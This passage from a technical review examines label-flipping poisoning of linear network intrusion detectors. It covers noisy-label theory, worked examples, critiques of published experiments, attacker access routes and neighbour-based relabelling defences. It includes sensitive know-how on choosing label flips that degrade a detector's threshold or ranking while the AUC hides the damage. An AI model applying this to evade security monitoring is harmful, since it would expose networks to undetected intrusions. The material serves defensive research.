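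This estimate does not work with ordinary logistic regression. Its probabilities approach 1 for extreme flows however noisy the labels are, so they cannot show a ceiling at 0.7. For the same reason, logistic regression only approximates the thresholds in the table. Fitted to unlimited data with 30% of attacks relabelled, it gives a flatter curve that crosses 1/2 at x = 2.63 instead of 2.56, and the TPR falls to about 26.5% instead of 29%. This misfit does not change the order of the flows when there is only one feature, but with several it can also change the direction of the weight vector, as in the four examples where logistic loss failed.

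An alarm quota avoids the problem without an estimate of the flip rates. The operator sorts the flows by score and inspects the top 622 of every 10,000, the number the clean detector flagged. Those 622 contain 461 attacks and 161 benign flows whether or not someone has relabelled 300 attacks at random. However, a quota produces the same number of alarms on a quiet day as during a large intrusion.

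### Chosen flips lower the curve itself

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can change the direction of the weight vector, and then changing the threshold cannot restore the original ROC curve. To measure the effect, we can add a second feature x₂ that is independent of x and has a standard normal distribution in both classes. It carries no information about attacks, and least squares trained on clean labels gives it a weight of zero.

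Now the attacker takes the 300 benign flows with the lowest x₂ and relabels them as "attack". This associates low x₂ with the label "attack", so the covariances between features and label change from (0.36, 0) to (0.348, −0.134). The features are uncorrelated, with variances 1.36 and 1, so the new weights are (0.256, −0.134), which turns the weight vector by 28 degrees. Along the new direction, the gap between the class means shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 2 cos 28° = 1.77.

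| 300 relabelled flows | Turn | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks at random | 0° | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| Attacks with the highest x₂ | 21° | 0.907 | 32% | 11% |
| Benign flows with the lowest x₂ | 28° | 0.895 | 29% | 9% |

The thresholds in this table give exactly the stated FPR on correctly labelled traffic, so the losses come only from how the detector ranks flows. Relabelling benign flows was nearly harmless when they were chosen at random, but it does more damage than relabelling attacks when the attacker picks the flows. This is because the attacker can find more extreme values of x₂ among 9,000 benign flows than among 1,000 attacks.

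The averages also understate the danger from attacks with a high x₂. At an FPR of 1%, the clean detector catches 37% of attacks at any x₂, but the detector trained with the flips in the last row catches only 5% of attacks with x₂ = 2. An intruder who can shape both the traffic and the labels would send attacks with a high x₂.

### Why the left edge of the curve matters most

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them from attacks, and a detector catches 95 of those attack flows. The usefulness of its alarms then depends almost entirely on its false positive rate.

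| FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Stefan Axelsson brought this base-rate argument to intrusion detection around 2000. When attacks are rare, even a low FPR produces more false alarms than there are attacks, and analysts who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false soon stop reading them. The detector therefore has to operate at the far left of the ROC curve, perhaps at an FPR of 0.1% or less.

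The AUC gives that region almost no weight. It equals the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the part below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001. A poisoned detector could lose every detection there and still have nearly the same AUC. In the example with two features, the flips in the last row remove about a third of the detections at an FPR of 0.1% but lower the AUC by less than 3%.

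Random flips that leave the ranking intact cannot cause this kind of loss, but the theorem about ranking assumes unlimited data and a model that fits. A report that the AUC "hardly changed" also does not show that the true positive rate stayed the same at low false positive rates.

### Two measures that random flips leave alone

Menon and colleagues asked which performance measures a learner can optimise on noisy labels without knowing how noisy the labels are. Let α be the share of records labelled "attack" that are benign, and β the share of records labelled "benign" that are attacks. In the first example, relabelling 300 attacks as benign gives α = 0 and β = 300/9,300 = 3.2%.

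Their answer begins with the balanced error, the average of the FPR and the share of missed attacks. For any detector,

balanced error on noisy labels = (1 − α − β) × balanced error on clean labels + (α + β)/2.

If α + β is below 1, the detector with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest balanced error on the clean labels. The same formula applies to the AUC. A detector minimises the balanced error by raising an alarm when its estimated probability of an attack exceeds the share of training records labelled "attack". In the example, that share is 10% with clean labels and 7% with flipped labels, and both thresholds fall at x = 1.

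Such a threshold would be useless to most operators. At x = 1 the detector catches 84% of attacks, but its FPR is 16%, which means about 160,000 false alarms a day on the network with a million flows a day. The balanced error gives equal weight to a percentage point of FPR and a percentage point of missed attacks, which contradicts the base-rate argument.

Menon and colleagues also show that, apart from the balanced error, no measure built from the two error rates has a best threshold that a learner can always find without knowing α, β or the true share of attacks. The balanced error's immunity to flipped labels therefore does not extend to a measure that suits rare attacks. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) still recommends the balanced error and the AUC when classes are unbalanced and labels are noisy. That is good advice for comparing rankings, but it does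 not help an operator choose a threshold.

Menon and colleagues tested the theory by flipping labels at random in several public data sets, 100 times at each noise level, and measuring errors on clean test labels. The table gives the share of misordered pairs (1 − AUC) and the balanced error.

| Flip rates (positive / negative class) | Spam email: misordered pairs | Spam email: balanced error | Digits: misordered pairs | Digits: balanced error |
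|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 2.49% | 6.93% | 0.92% | 3.63% |
| 10% / 0 | 2.67% | 7.10% | 0.95% | 3.56% |
| 10% / 20% | 3.01% | 7.66% | 0.97% | 3.63% |
| 20% / 40% | 4.91% | 10.52% | 1.17% | 4.06% |

On the digits, flipping a fifth of one class and two-fifths of the other did little harm. On the smaller spam set, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951, which means the number of misordered pairs almost doubled. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes unlimited data, because noise makes every estimate from limited data less precise. The experiments used a small neural network, partly because a linear logistic model cannot represent noisy probabilities correctly, so they are weaker evidence about linear detectors.

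The theorem also does not fully describe a trained detector, because its formulas hold for counts of errors and of misordered pairs, while training minimises a smoother loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) analyses training with such losses on noisy labels. To train for a high AUC, a learner takes one record labelled "attack" and one labelled "benign" and applies the loss to the difference between their scores. With noisy labels, some pairs consist of two attacks or two benign flows, and others have their labels swapped. Each kind of wrong pair adds a term containing the sum of the loss at a score difference and the loss at its negative.

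If that sum is constant, as it is for the linear loss, the extra terms do not affect which rule comes out best. With logistic, hinge or squared loss, the extra terms penalise large differences between scores and can lead to a different ranking. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that losses with a constant sum did significantly better than many common alternatives on corrupted labels. However, the scores from these losses do not convert into attack probabilities, so an operator who uses such a loss to protect the ranking cannot apply the formula for correcting the threshold.

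### When the test labels are wrong too

Wrong labels in the evaluation data distort the measurements even if training was perfect. Suppose again that shares α and β of the records labelled "attack" and "benign" belong to the other class, and that the errors do not depend on the detector's scores. Then

measured TPR = (1 − α)TPR + αFPR
measured FPR = (1 − β)FPR + βTPR
measured AUC − 1/2 = (1 − α − β)(AUC − 1/2).

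A few wrong test labels hardly change the measured AUC but can greatly inflate a low FPR. Suppose β, the share of test samples labelled benign that are really attacks, is 0.5%. A true AUC of 0.99 is then measured as 0.988. With a TPR of 95% and a true FPR of 0.1%, the measured FPR is 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.5% × 95% = 0.57%, almost six times the true rate. Most of the apparent false alarms are real attacks mislabelled as benign.

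This error can reverse a comparison between detectors. A second detector with a TPR of only 60% and twice the true FPR, 0.2%, would have a measured FPR of 0.50%. It would appear to raise fewer false alarms than the first because it misses more of the hidden attacks.

It is possible to solve the equations for the true rates, as Blanchard and colleagues do in a slightly different form:

FPR = ((1 − α) × measured FPR − β × measured TPR) / (1 − α − β).

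When the FPR is low, its estimate is extremely sensitive to β. In the example, an analyst who takes β to be 0.4% instead of 0.5% gets an FPR of 0.20%, and one who takes it to be 0.6% gets almost zero. Rechecking the alarms is more reliable. Among 100,000 test flows labelled "benign", the detector flags about 574, of which 475 are attacks. An analyst who examines those 574 flows can measure the FPR without examining the other 99,426. Rechecking does not correct the TPR, because it does not find attacks that both the labels and the detector missed.

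Flips that reach both the training and the test data are worse, because testing then fails to reveal the damage. In the first example, relabelling 300 attacks moves the threshold from 2.10 to 2.56 and lowers accuracy on clean labels from 93.0% to 92.4%. On test data with the same share of attacks relabelled, the poisoned threshold scores 93.7% and the original one 93.2%, so an operator who compared them on such data would keep the poisoned one.

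The formulas fail if errors in the test labels depend on the features. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks are of a new kind that the labelling tool records as benign and the detector misses. If the detector catches 760 of the other 800, its measured TPR is 95%, but its true TPR is 76%. This error does not raise the measured FPR, because the 200 mislabelled attacks trigger no alarms.

### Setting a threshold from flipped labels

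Many operators want to cap the FPR and catch as many attacks as that cap allows, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. They usually hold back some records labelled "benign", score them, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it.

Attacks with a "benign" label push that threshold up. A share β of the held-back records are attacks, and the detector flags a share TPR of them, so the measured FPR is at least β × TPR. To keep it below the cap, the operator must accept

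TPR ≤ cap / β.

If the measured FPR is capped at 0.1% and β, the share of benign-labeled examples that are actually attacks, is 0.5%, the detector can catch at most 20% of attacks, however well it ranks them. Blanchard and colleagues note that, for any useful detector, the measured FPR equals the true FPR only if no attacks are labeled "benign".

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the loss with the same two bell curves as above. When 15% of the records labelled "benign" are attacks and the cap is 5%, the threshold is 2.52. The true FPR is then only 0.6%, and the TPR is 30%. At a true FPR of 5%, the TPR would be 64%.

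The standard procedure also allows for chance. It picks the threshold from the sorted scores so that the FPR exceeds the cap with at most a chosen probability δ. With n held-back records this is possible only if (1 − cap)ⁿ ≤ δ. For a cap of 5% and δ = 5%, 59 records are enough, but for a cap of 0.1% the operator needs 2,995. Yao and colleagues add a correction for label noise. At each possible threshold they estimate the gap between the measured and the true FPR,

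gap = β / (1 − α − β) × (measured TPR − measured FPR),

subtract it, and choose the lowest threshold that still respects the cap. The correction needs no clean labels, but it does need values for α and β.

They tested it on 4,601 emails, using 921 for training, and counted legitimate emails flagged as spam as false positives. They flipped labels so that 5% of each recorded class was wrong, set both the cap and δ to 10%, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. These are the results for logistic regression.

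| Share of wrong labels that the method assumed | Runs in which the FPR exceeded the cap | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.2% |
| 3% | 2.8% | 25.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| 7% | 23.1% | 16.5% |

Assuming too little label noise keeps the error under the cap but reduces detections, while assuming too much can push the error above the cap. With linear discriminant analysis, assuming 3% noise missed 31.4% of spam, the same as with no correction. An estimate that is right on average is too high about half the time, and in a simulation with such estimates, the error exceeded the cap in about 20% of runs instead of 10%. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on experts to supply figures that are certainly not too high. An operator who suspects an attack may not know any such figure except zero, which is the same as making no correction.

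The correction also assumes random flips, but an attacker can choose which labels to flip in order to move the threshold. In the one-feature example, suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of a random sample of the records labelled "benign" score above it, and the attacker can flip 90 of the 10,000 labels.

| 90 relabelled flows | Threshold on x | True FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% |
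| Attacks at random | 2.46 | 0.7% | 32% |
| Attacks with the highest scores | 3.36 | 0.04% | 9% |
| Benign flows with the highest scores | 2.06 | 2.0% | 48% |

When 90 of the most blatant attacks are labeled benign, they use up almost the entire 1% false positive allowance, and the threshold must rise until the detector misses 91% of attacks. The ranking stays the same because a rule with one feature has no direction for the flips to change. An attacker can therefore spoil the operating point with far fewer flips than it would take to spoil the ranking, and the AUC would not reveal the damage. An alarm quota would defeat this particular attack because the quota doesn't depend on labels.

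### A test that separates the two kinds of damage

A sound experiment needs unflipped test labels that are accurate enough for the false positive rate (FPR) being measured. If an FPR of 0.1% must be measured to within a tenth of its value, fewer than about one in 10,000 test flows labelled "benign" can be attacks that the detector would flag. Staging attacks with exact logs and manually checking every apparent false alarm could bring the labels close to that accuracy.

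The test set must also be large. Among 1,000 benign flows, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% raises one false alarm on average, which is too few to estimate the FPR reliably. Among 100,000, it raises about 100, give or take 20. The precision of the TPR estimate depends on the number of attacks. For a TPR near 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points with 40 attacks and less than two with 1,000.

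Researchers should report the true positive rate at one or two fixed low false positive rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, as the main result, with the whole ROC curve as a supplement. They should plot the true positive rate against the flip budget, with separate curves for attacks relabelled as benign and benign flows relabelled as attacks, because the two directions have opposite effects on the threshold. Each plot should also show results for random flips of the same number and direction. Repeating every run with new training samples and new flips shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Menon and colleagues used 100 repetitions, and Yao and colleagues used 1,000.

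Such experiments can most easily give misleading results through their choice of threshold. An operator whose training labels are poisoned rarely has a clean set for tuning, so the experiment should also set the threshold from the flipped labels or from unlabelled traffic. It should then compute a second TPR with a threshold that gives exactly the target FPR on the clean test data. The second TPR isolates the damage to the ranking, and the difference between the two TPRs is the effect of the misplaced threshold. Both measurements should use penalties and other settings tuned only on the flipped data.

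This test would show whether flips spoil the ranking or only the threshold if it were run on flows from several real networks, with flips an attacker could plausibly make. If chosen flips of 1% of the labels left the second TPR within the spread of repeated clean runs on every network, the ranking would be safe at that budget, and operators could concentrate on setting thresholds. If that TPR fell well below the figure for random flips, operators would need to protect or clean the labels, since no threshold could recover the lost detections. If it fell on only some networks, the result would support the view that the effect depends on the data, provided the experimenters could predict which networks were vulnerable before flipping any labels.

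## What experiments on security data show, and whether attackers can change the labels

The effect of flipped labels on linear detectors varies between experiments on intrusion and malware data. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raised the accuracy of logistic regression by one percentage point in one study and lowered it by 15 in another. Some of the difference comes from the data, and some probably comes from how the researchers scored the detectors. Whether such figures apply to a working network also depends on who could change its labels and how many they could change.

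### Random flips on security data

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on three datasets of traffic from connected devices: CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. The models were logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the last. Label flipping lowered accuracy by "up to 40%", and logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy.

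That figure is the worst result across models and datasets, so it may come from the neural network. Wulnye and colleagues do not state how many labels they flipped, in which direction, or whether 40% means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. Logistic regression started at 83.9% accuracy on CICIoT2023, so a 40% drop would leave it at 44% under the first reading and 50% under the second.

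Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Logistic regression's F1-score on CICIoT2023 was only 53.9% before any flips, and the study reports neither false positive rates nor ROC curves. The sample has 1,048,575 records, exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel sheet, so a spreadsheet program may have truncated it.

*Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023) includes figures detailed enough to work out both error rates. Despite the title, the data are KDDCUP'99, connection records from a simulated military network of 1998. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random in one test, and flipped labels according to the records' distance from the decision boundary in another. The table gives accuracy on the test records.

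| Model | Clean labels | 20% random flips | Distance-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.8% | 87.0% | 54.9% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 84.7% | 84.8% | 56.9% |
| Random forest | 82.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 82.9% | 86.2% | 84.0% |

Random label flips raised logistic regression's true positive rate from 82.1% to 84.3% and its false positive rate from 9.2% to 9.5%. Only the random forest got worse in Butt and colleagues' table, although they write that every model did.

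Wrong labels probably did not cause the gains. Before any flips, a neural network in the same study scored 99.4% on validation records but 86.6% on test records, so the test traffic must differ from the training traffic. Given this mismatch and only one run per condition, a change of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The result is still consistent with linear rules tolerating random flips.

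Experiments on malware detectors provide related evidence, although these detectors classify files instead of traffic. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) used 216,352 Windows files with 54 features and randomly flipped the same share of malware and benign labels. Logistic regression's test accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.3% with 10% of labels flipped and to 77.6% with 20%. A linear SVM's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 67.0% with 10% flipped, but only to 75.4% with 20%.

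Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms*, compared six models, including logistic regression and an SVM, on spam, botnet, malware and cancer data. They used random and distance-based label flips, and measured accuracy, F1-score and AUC. They found that some models held up better than others on almost all of the data, but concluded that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the type of dataset.

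### When the test labels may be wrong as well

Aryal and colleagues state that they left the test data alone, but their figures are hard to reconcile with that. Logistic regression was right about 93.2% of its training files before the attack. If 10% of the labels flip and the rule stays the same, it should agree with

0.932 × 0.9 + 0.068 × 0.1 = 84.6%

of the flipped labels. The reported training accuracy was 84.5%, so the flips seem to have hardly changed the rule. It should then still have classified about 92% of correctly labelled test files correctly. The reported 83.3% is much closer to the 83.9% that the same calculation gives for test files with 10% of their labels flipped.

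The linear SVM's fall to 67.0% is even less plausible, because its training accuracy stayed within half a point of logistic regression's. Even with clean labels, a perceptron, which is also linear, scored 90.9% on training files and 75.4% on test files. A difference in how Aryal and colleagues prepared the two sets is a more likely cause of such gaps than overfitting, which is their explanation, because a linear rule with 54 weights can hardly overfit about 184,000 training files by 15 points.

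Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, trained a neural network to sort traffic from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset into benign flows and 14 kinds of attack. They flipped between 10% and 70% of the labels in each class to other classes. The table averages their results over seven mixes of attack and benign traffic.

| Flipped labels | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
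|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 98.1% | 88.1% | 68.3% | 48.8% | 29.3% |
| Clean accuracy × share of unflipped labels | 98.1% | 88.3% | 68.6% | 49.0% | 29.4% |

An undamaged network would produce almost exactly these figures if the test labels were wrong at the same rate. Flips in the training data alone should do much less harm, at least at first. When half of a class's labels are spread over 14 other classes, the correct label is still by far the most common, so the network could go on predicting it. The figures therefore suggest that the test labels were flipped too, although Mohammadian and colleagues describe their flips as changes to the training set. This inference makes the steep decline weak evidence that the flips damaged the network.

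Wrong test labels cannot explain the whole result of Wulnye and colleagues, because they would lower every model's accuracy by roughly the same proportion, and the tree-based models in that study lost less than logistic regression. But without knowing what share of labels was flipped, nobody can calculate how much of the 40% loss wrong test labels might explain.

### Flips near the boundary and far from it

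Butt and colleagues found that distance-based label flips damaged logistic regression far more than random flips did. After the distance-based flips, the model raised an alarm on 95.4% of attacks and 98.6% of benign records. A badly placed threshold can cause many false alarms, but it would not normally make benign records more likely than attacks to trigger one. The flips therefore probably damaged the model's ranking of records too. The comparison with 20% random flips may not be fair, because the researchers limited the distance-based flips using a distance of 0.5, which does not show how many labels they changed.

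In *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues controlled how many labels they flipped. They took 20,000 records from BoT-IoT, a dataset from a laboratory network, and flipped the labels of the training records nearest to an SVM's boundary or furthest from it. These are the results for the linear SVM.

| Labels flipped | Nearest: accuracy | Nearest: TPR | Nearest: precision | Furthest: accuracy | Furthest: TPR | Furthest: precision |
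|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% | 100% | 76% | 78% | 96% |
| 50% | 53% | 52% | 100% | 46% | 47% | 95% |

An SVM with a curved boundary did about as badly, with 80% or 81% accuracy after 20% flips.

Only 477 of the 20,000 records are benign, so precision would be high however the SVM classified them. Abrishami and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the steady precision that the SVM had no difficulty with benign records. If it flagged 78% of the attacks and every benign record, its precision would be 97% and its accuracy 76%. These are close to the figures reported for 20% of the furthest labels, which suggests a false positive rate close to 100%.

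The results of flipping the labels nearest the boundary are instead consistent with a detector that passes almost all benign traffic and misses 18% of the attacks. Attacks make up 97.6% of these data, so most of the records nearest the boundary are attacks. Relabelling them as benign amounts to moving the boundary past them. If that is what happened, the flips left the detector's ranking of records intact, and an operator could recover most of the missed attacks by lowering the threshold. Flipping the labels furthest from the boundary seems to have done damage that changing the threshold could not repair.

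The class imbalance may also explain why flipping the nearest labels did so much harm in the BoT-IoT experiment and so little in the 2012 experiments by Xiao and colleagues, which used equal numbers from each class. Even the smallest budget, 5% of the labels, allowed about 800 flips in each training round, but only about 380 training records were benign, so most of the records labelled "benign" were attacks.

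Abrishami and colleagues also tested the curved-boundary SVM with flips restricted to one kind of attack. As they relabelled more records of that kind, the SVM missed more of those attacks. An intruder who plans to use only one technique could therefore flip only the labels for that technique. The study did not repeat this test with a linear SVM.

### Trees and neural networks

Tree ensembles often seemed more robust to label flips than linear models. Both tree ensembles in the KDDCUP'99 experiment withstood the distance-based flips, perhaps because those flips targeted a boundary that the trees did not share. In the malware experiment, flipping 20% of labels reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points for the random forest and 15 for logistic regression. But the forest's accuracy was only 83.7% before the attack, and logistic regression was still more accurate afterward.

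Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found the opposite order of robustness on another malware task, classifying 8,054 programs into seven families. An SVM kept almost all of its roughly 96% accuracy until they had flipped more than 60% of the labels at random, while a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly from the first flips.

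The number of families probably explains much of the SVM's resilience. If 60% of a family's labels are flipped evenly among the other six, each wrong family receives 10% and the correct one keeps 40%. The correct label remains the most common until about 86% have been flipped. With only two classes, "attack" and "benign", the correct label loses its majority at 50%. Bhargava and Stamp do not state which kernel their SVM used, so it may not have been linear.

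Results for neural networks varied just as much. In the seven-family experiment, a small neural network was slightly more robust than the SVM. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* reports that its detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% after label flips in the stored examples it reuses whenever it learns new attacks.

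### When several organisations train one detector

In federated learning, each participant controls its own labels, so an attacker's access is easiest to explain there. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated three organisations that each trained a random forest of 100 trees on part of CICIDS2017. A server pooled the 300 trees and took a majority vote. One participant flipped up to 60% of its labels, but the shared detector's accuracy never fell below 99.94%, because the 200 trees trained on unflipped labels outvoted the other 100.

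The accuracy of the attacker's own forest fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. That is still puzzlingly high, because randomly reversing 60% of the labels in a two-class dataset makes most of them wrong, so a model trained on them should be wrong more often than right. The result comes from a single simulation, and Muallem and colleagues left logistic regression to future work.

With a linear detector, the server usually averages the participants' weights, since there are no trees to count. Averaging gives each participant some influence over the direction of the boundary. Suppose three participants each fit least squares to the four kinds of flow from the earlier examples, with the same mix of traffic, and one of them flips labels.

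| The participant's flips | Its own weights | Averaged weights | Turn of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.67, −0.33) | (0.67, −0.33) | 0° |
| 60% of its labels at random | (−0.13, 0.07) | (0.40, −0.20) | 0° |
| All attacks at (1, −1) and all benign flows at (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.44, 0.11) | 41° |

Random flips reverse the participant's own detector but only shorten the averaged weights. In the last row, the attacker flips fewer labels (half of its own and a sixth of the total) but turns the shared boundary by 41 degrees. With 50 participants, the same flips would turn it by only 1.4 degrees. This example assumes that all participants see the same mix of traffic. If only one participant sees a particular attack, the others have no correct labels to offset the false ones.

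Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) systematically studied label flipping against collaborative intrusion detectors in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*. The effects ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the data, and the attacks were hard to counter when participants had different kinds of traffic. The

 paper also provides tools for extending the tests to other models, which researchers could use to study linear detectors.

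### From laboratory traffic to a network

A flip budget from one of these datasets can be meaningless on a real network, where attacks are much rarer. Attacks make up about 20% of CICIDS2017 and 98% of the BoT-IoT sample. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, flipping 20% of all labels at random creates about 2,000 false "attack" labels for each real attack, which no plausible attacker or labelling tool would do. Relabelling every attack as benign would change only 0.01% of the labels.

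The public datasets also contain wrong labels before any attack. Butt and colleagues list mislabelled and redundant records among the known flaws of KDDCUP'99. High accuracy does not rule out wrong labels, because a detector can learn labelling mistakes that also appear in the test data. A score of 99.96% on CICIDS2017 therefore measures how well a detector reproduces the labels, which may differ from how well it finds attacks.

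Near-duplicate records can make random label flips look harmless. Flooding attacks produce thousands of almost identical flows, and if 20% of the labels on 1,000 such flows are flipped, the 800 correct labels still outnumber the 200 wrong ones. When researchers split the data at random, near-copies also end up in both the training and test sets, so a detector can score well by recognising flows it has already seen. A new attack on a real network may provide only a few training records, without enough copies to offset the flipped labels.

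By contrast, the rarest attacks are vulnerable because an attacker can mislabel most of their records by changing only a few labels. CIC-IDS2017 has 2.8 million records, but only 11 are of Heartbleed, an attack that reads secrets from a server's memory. An attacker would need to relabel only six of those as benign to mislabel the majority.

Except in the distance-based tests, the researchers also flipped labels at random, which measures tolerance of careless labelling rather than of a deliberate attack. Almost none of the studies with detailed results report AUC values or detection at a fixed false positive rate. Aryal and colleagues plot ROC curves, but possible errors in their test data limit what the curves can show.

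### Who could change the labels

Aryal and colleagues concede that in most scenarios an attacker is unlikely to reach the training data. Changing labels may also be a poor use of an intruder's access. Someone who can edit a company's label files can perhaps also exempt an address from monitoring or switch off a sensor, which works immediately, without waiting for the detector to be retrained. On this view, an attacker who can flip any 20% of the labels, as some experiments allow, already has enough access to evade detection without flipping them.

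The best argument that attackers can change labels is that when a security vendor trains on its customers' verdicts, outsiders have a legitimate way to supply labels. Customers can relabel only flows the detector has already flagged, but these include the blatant attacks that harmed the threshold most when relabelled in the previous section's example.

One honest-looking customer among hundreds would rarely have enough alarms to affect the detector. But an attacker who buys the product could generate as many alarms as he needs by attacking his own network, then dismiss them all as false. This adds mislabelled records instead of changing the labels on existing ones, so it is not strictly label flipping. It works only if the vendor neither checks customers' verdicts nor limits each customer's share of the training data.

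Attackers could also change labels through shared data. Aryal and colleagues argue that attackers could poison VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files from its users, and that false reports could mislead a spam filter. In network traffic data, deleting one line from the ground-truth file of the labelling tool HERA could mislabel thousands of flows.

Insiders have the widest access. Muallem and colleagues model their attacker as either an insider or a participant whose labelling system has been compromised through a supplier. An insider could also disable a sensor, but a colleague might notice that the same day. False labels leave the sensors and written rules untouched. They can also affect each new version of the detector until someone corrects them, but only if the organisation keeps old labels and retrains on them.

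| Route | Labels within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer feedback | alarms on the customer's own network, marked as false | the vendor's checks and each customer's share of the data |
| Federated participant | all of its own records, in both directions | the number of honest participants |
| Shared dataset | whatever the attacker submits or edits | whether users verify the labels |
| Insider with the label files | potentially all of them | logs, reviews and backups |

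There is much less evidence that attackers use these routes. The real incident that Aryal and colleagues cite as data poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016. It shows that outsiders will corrupt a system that learns from them, but it involved neither a detector nor attack labels. The experiments on intrusion data all simulate the flips. A company that discovered altered labels might not report them, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks never happen. It also gives no basis for assuming that an attacker can flip any particular number of labels.

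### A test on working detectors

A convincing experiment would measure which labels an attacker can change as well as how much the changes harm the detector. A vendor could give testers one kind of access at a time, such as a customer account, an analyst's account or membership in a federated training group. Over a month, it would record which labels the testers changed and how many of the changes its staff noticed.

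Researchers would then train one linear detector on the vendor's real traffic with the testers' unnoticed flips, and another on the same traffic with an equal number of random flips in the same direction. They would test both on the following month's traffic from several networks, with hand-checked labels, no near-copies of training flows, and the previous section's measurements at fixed false positive rates. If the testers' flips reduce detections by no more than the ordinary month-to-month variation, the laboratory results exaggerate the danger from that foothold. If they reduce detections by clearly more than that, and the random flips do not, an attacker can do harm with a realistic number of flips.

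## Cleaning labels and training to withstand flips

An operator who suspects that some training labels are false rarely knows which ones, and sometimes cannot determine this from the data. In the earlier example of 40 identical attacks, relabelling 20 of them produces the same training set as relabelling 20 of 40 benign flows. Every defence therefore adds an assumption, such as that similar flows share a label or that flips occur at random and at a known rate. An attacker who can violate the assumption can defeat the defence, which sometimes then makes the damage worse.

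### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

The defence that Paudice and colleagues tested alongside their greedy attack relies on the similarity of neighbours. It changes the labels before a linear classifier trains on them:

1. For each training record, find the k other records closest to it, measured by straight-line distance between the feature values.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
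3. If the share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the record that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
4. Repeat the whole pass, if desired, until no label changes.

Harmful flips usually fall on records far from the decision boundary, where a false label differs from the labels around it. The table applies the rule with k = 5 and η = 0.5. Each position lists packets in thousands and duration in seconds.

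| Flow | Recorded label | Five nearest neighbours | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood at (9.0, 1.0) | benign (flipped) | attacks at (8.8, 1.0), (9.1, 1.2), (9.3, 0.9), (8.7, 1.1), (9.2, 0.7) | attack |
| Password guessing at (1.0, 4.0) | attack (correct) | attacks at (1.1, 4.1), (0.9, 4.1); benign flows at (0.7, 3.9), (1.2, 3.7), (1.0, 3.6) | benign |

The rule corrects the flood's label but wrongly relabels the password-guessing flow as benign. The other two password-guessing flows also have two attack and three benign neighbours, so the rule relabels them too. Raising η to 0.8 would preserve all three attack labels, because only 60% of each flow's neighbours are benign, and would still correct the flood's label.

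In the experiments, however, a higher η made the defence weaker, and Paudice and colleagues set it to 0.5. With two classes, one label always has at least half the votes, so every record then takes the majority label of its neighbours. They trained on 100 records at a time from the breast cancer, digit and spam data, and averaged over ten random splits. With 20% of labels flipped by their own attack, the defended classifier did about as well as on clean data for breast cancer and spam, and very slightly worse for the digits. Without an attack, the defence raised the error a little.

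A larger k worked better when many labels were false, and a smaller k worked better when few were. To see why, suppose every flow in a region truly belongs to one class and flips occur at random. The table gives the calculated share of labels that are wrong after one pass.

| Labels flipped in the region | k = 5 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

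Once more than half the labels in a region are false, relabelling spreads the error, and a larger k spreads it faster.

Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted records that the attacker could not alter. The training set also held 100 records, so a defender could have ignored the suspect data and trained on the trusted records alone. They reply that operators usually curate a small part of the data before deployment, then retrain on much more data from untrusted sources. This is reasonable, but their experiment did not use those proportions.

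### What relabelling does to rare attacks

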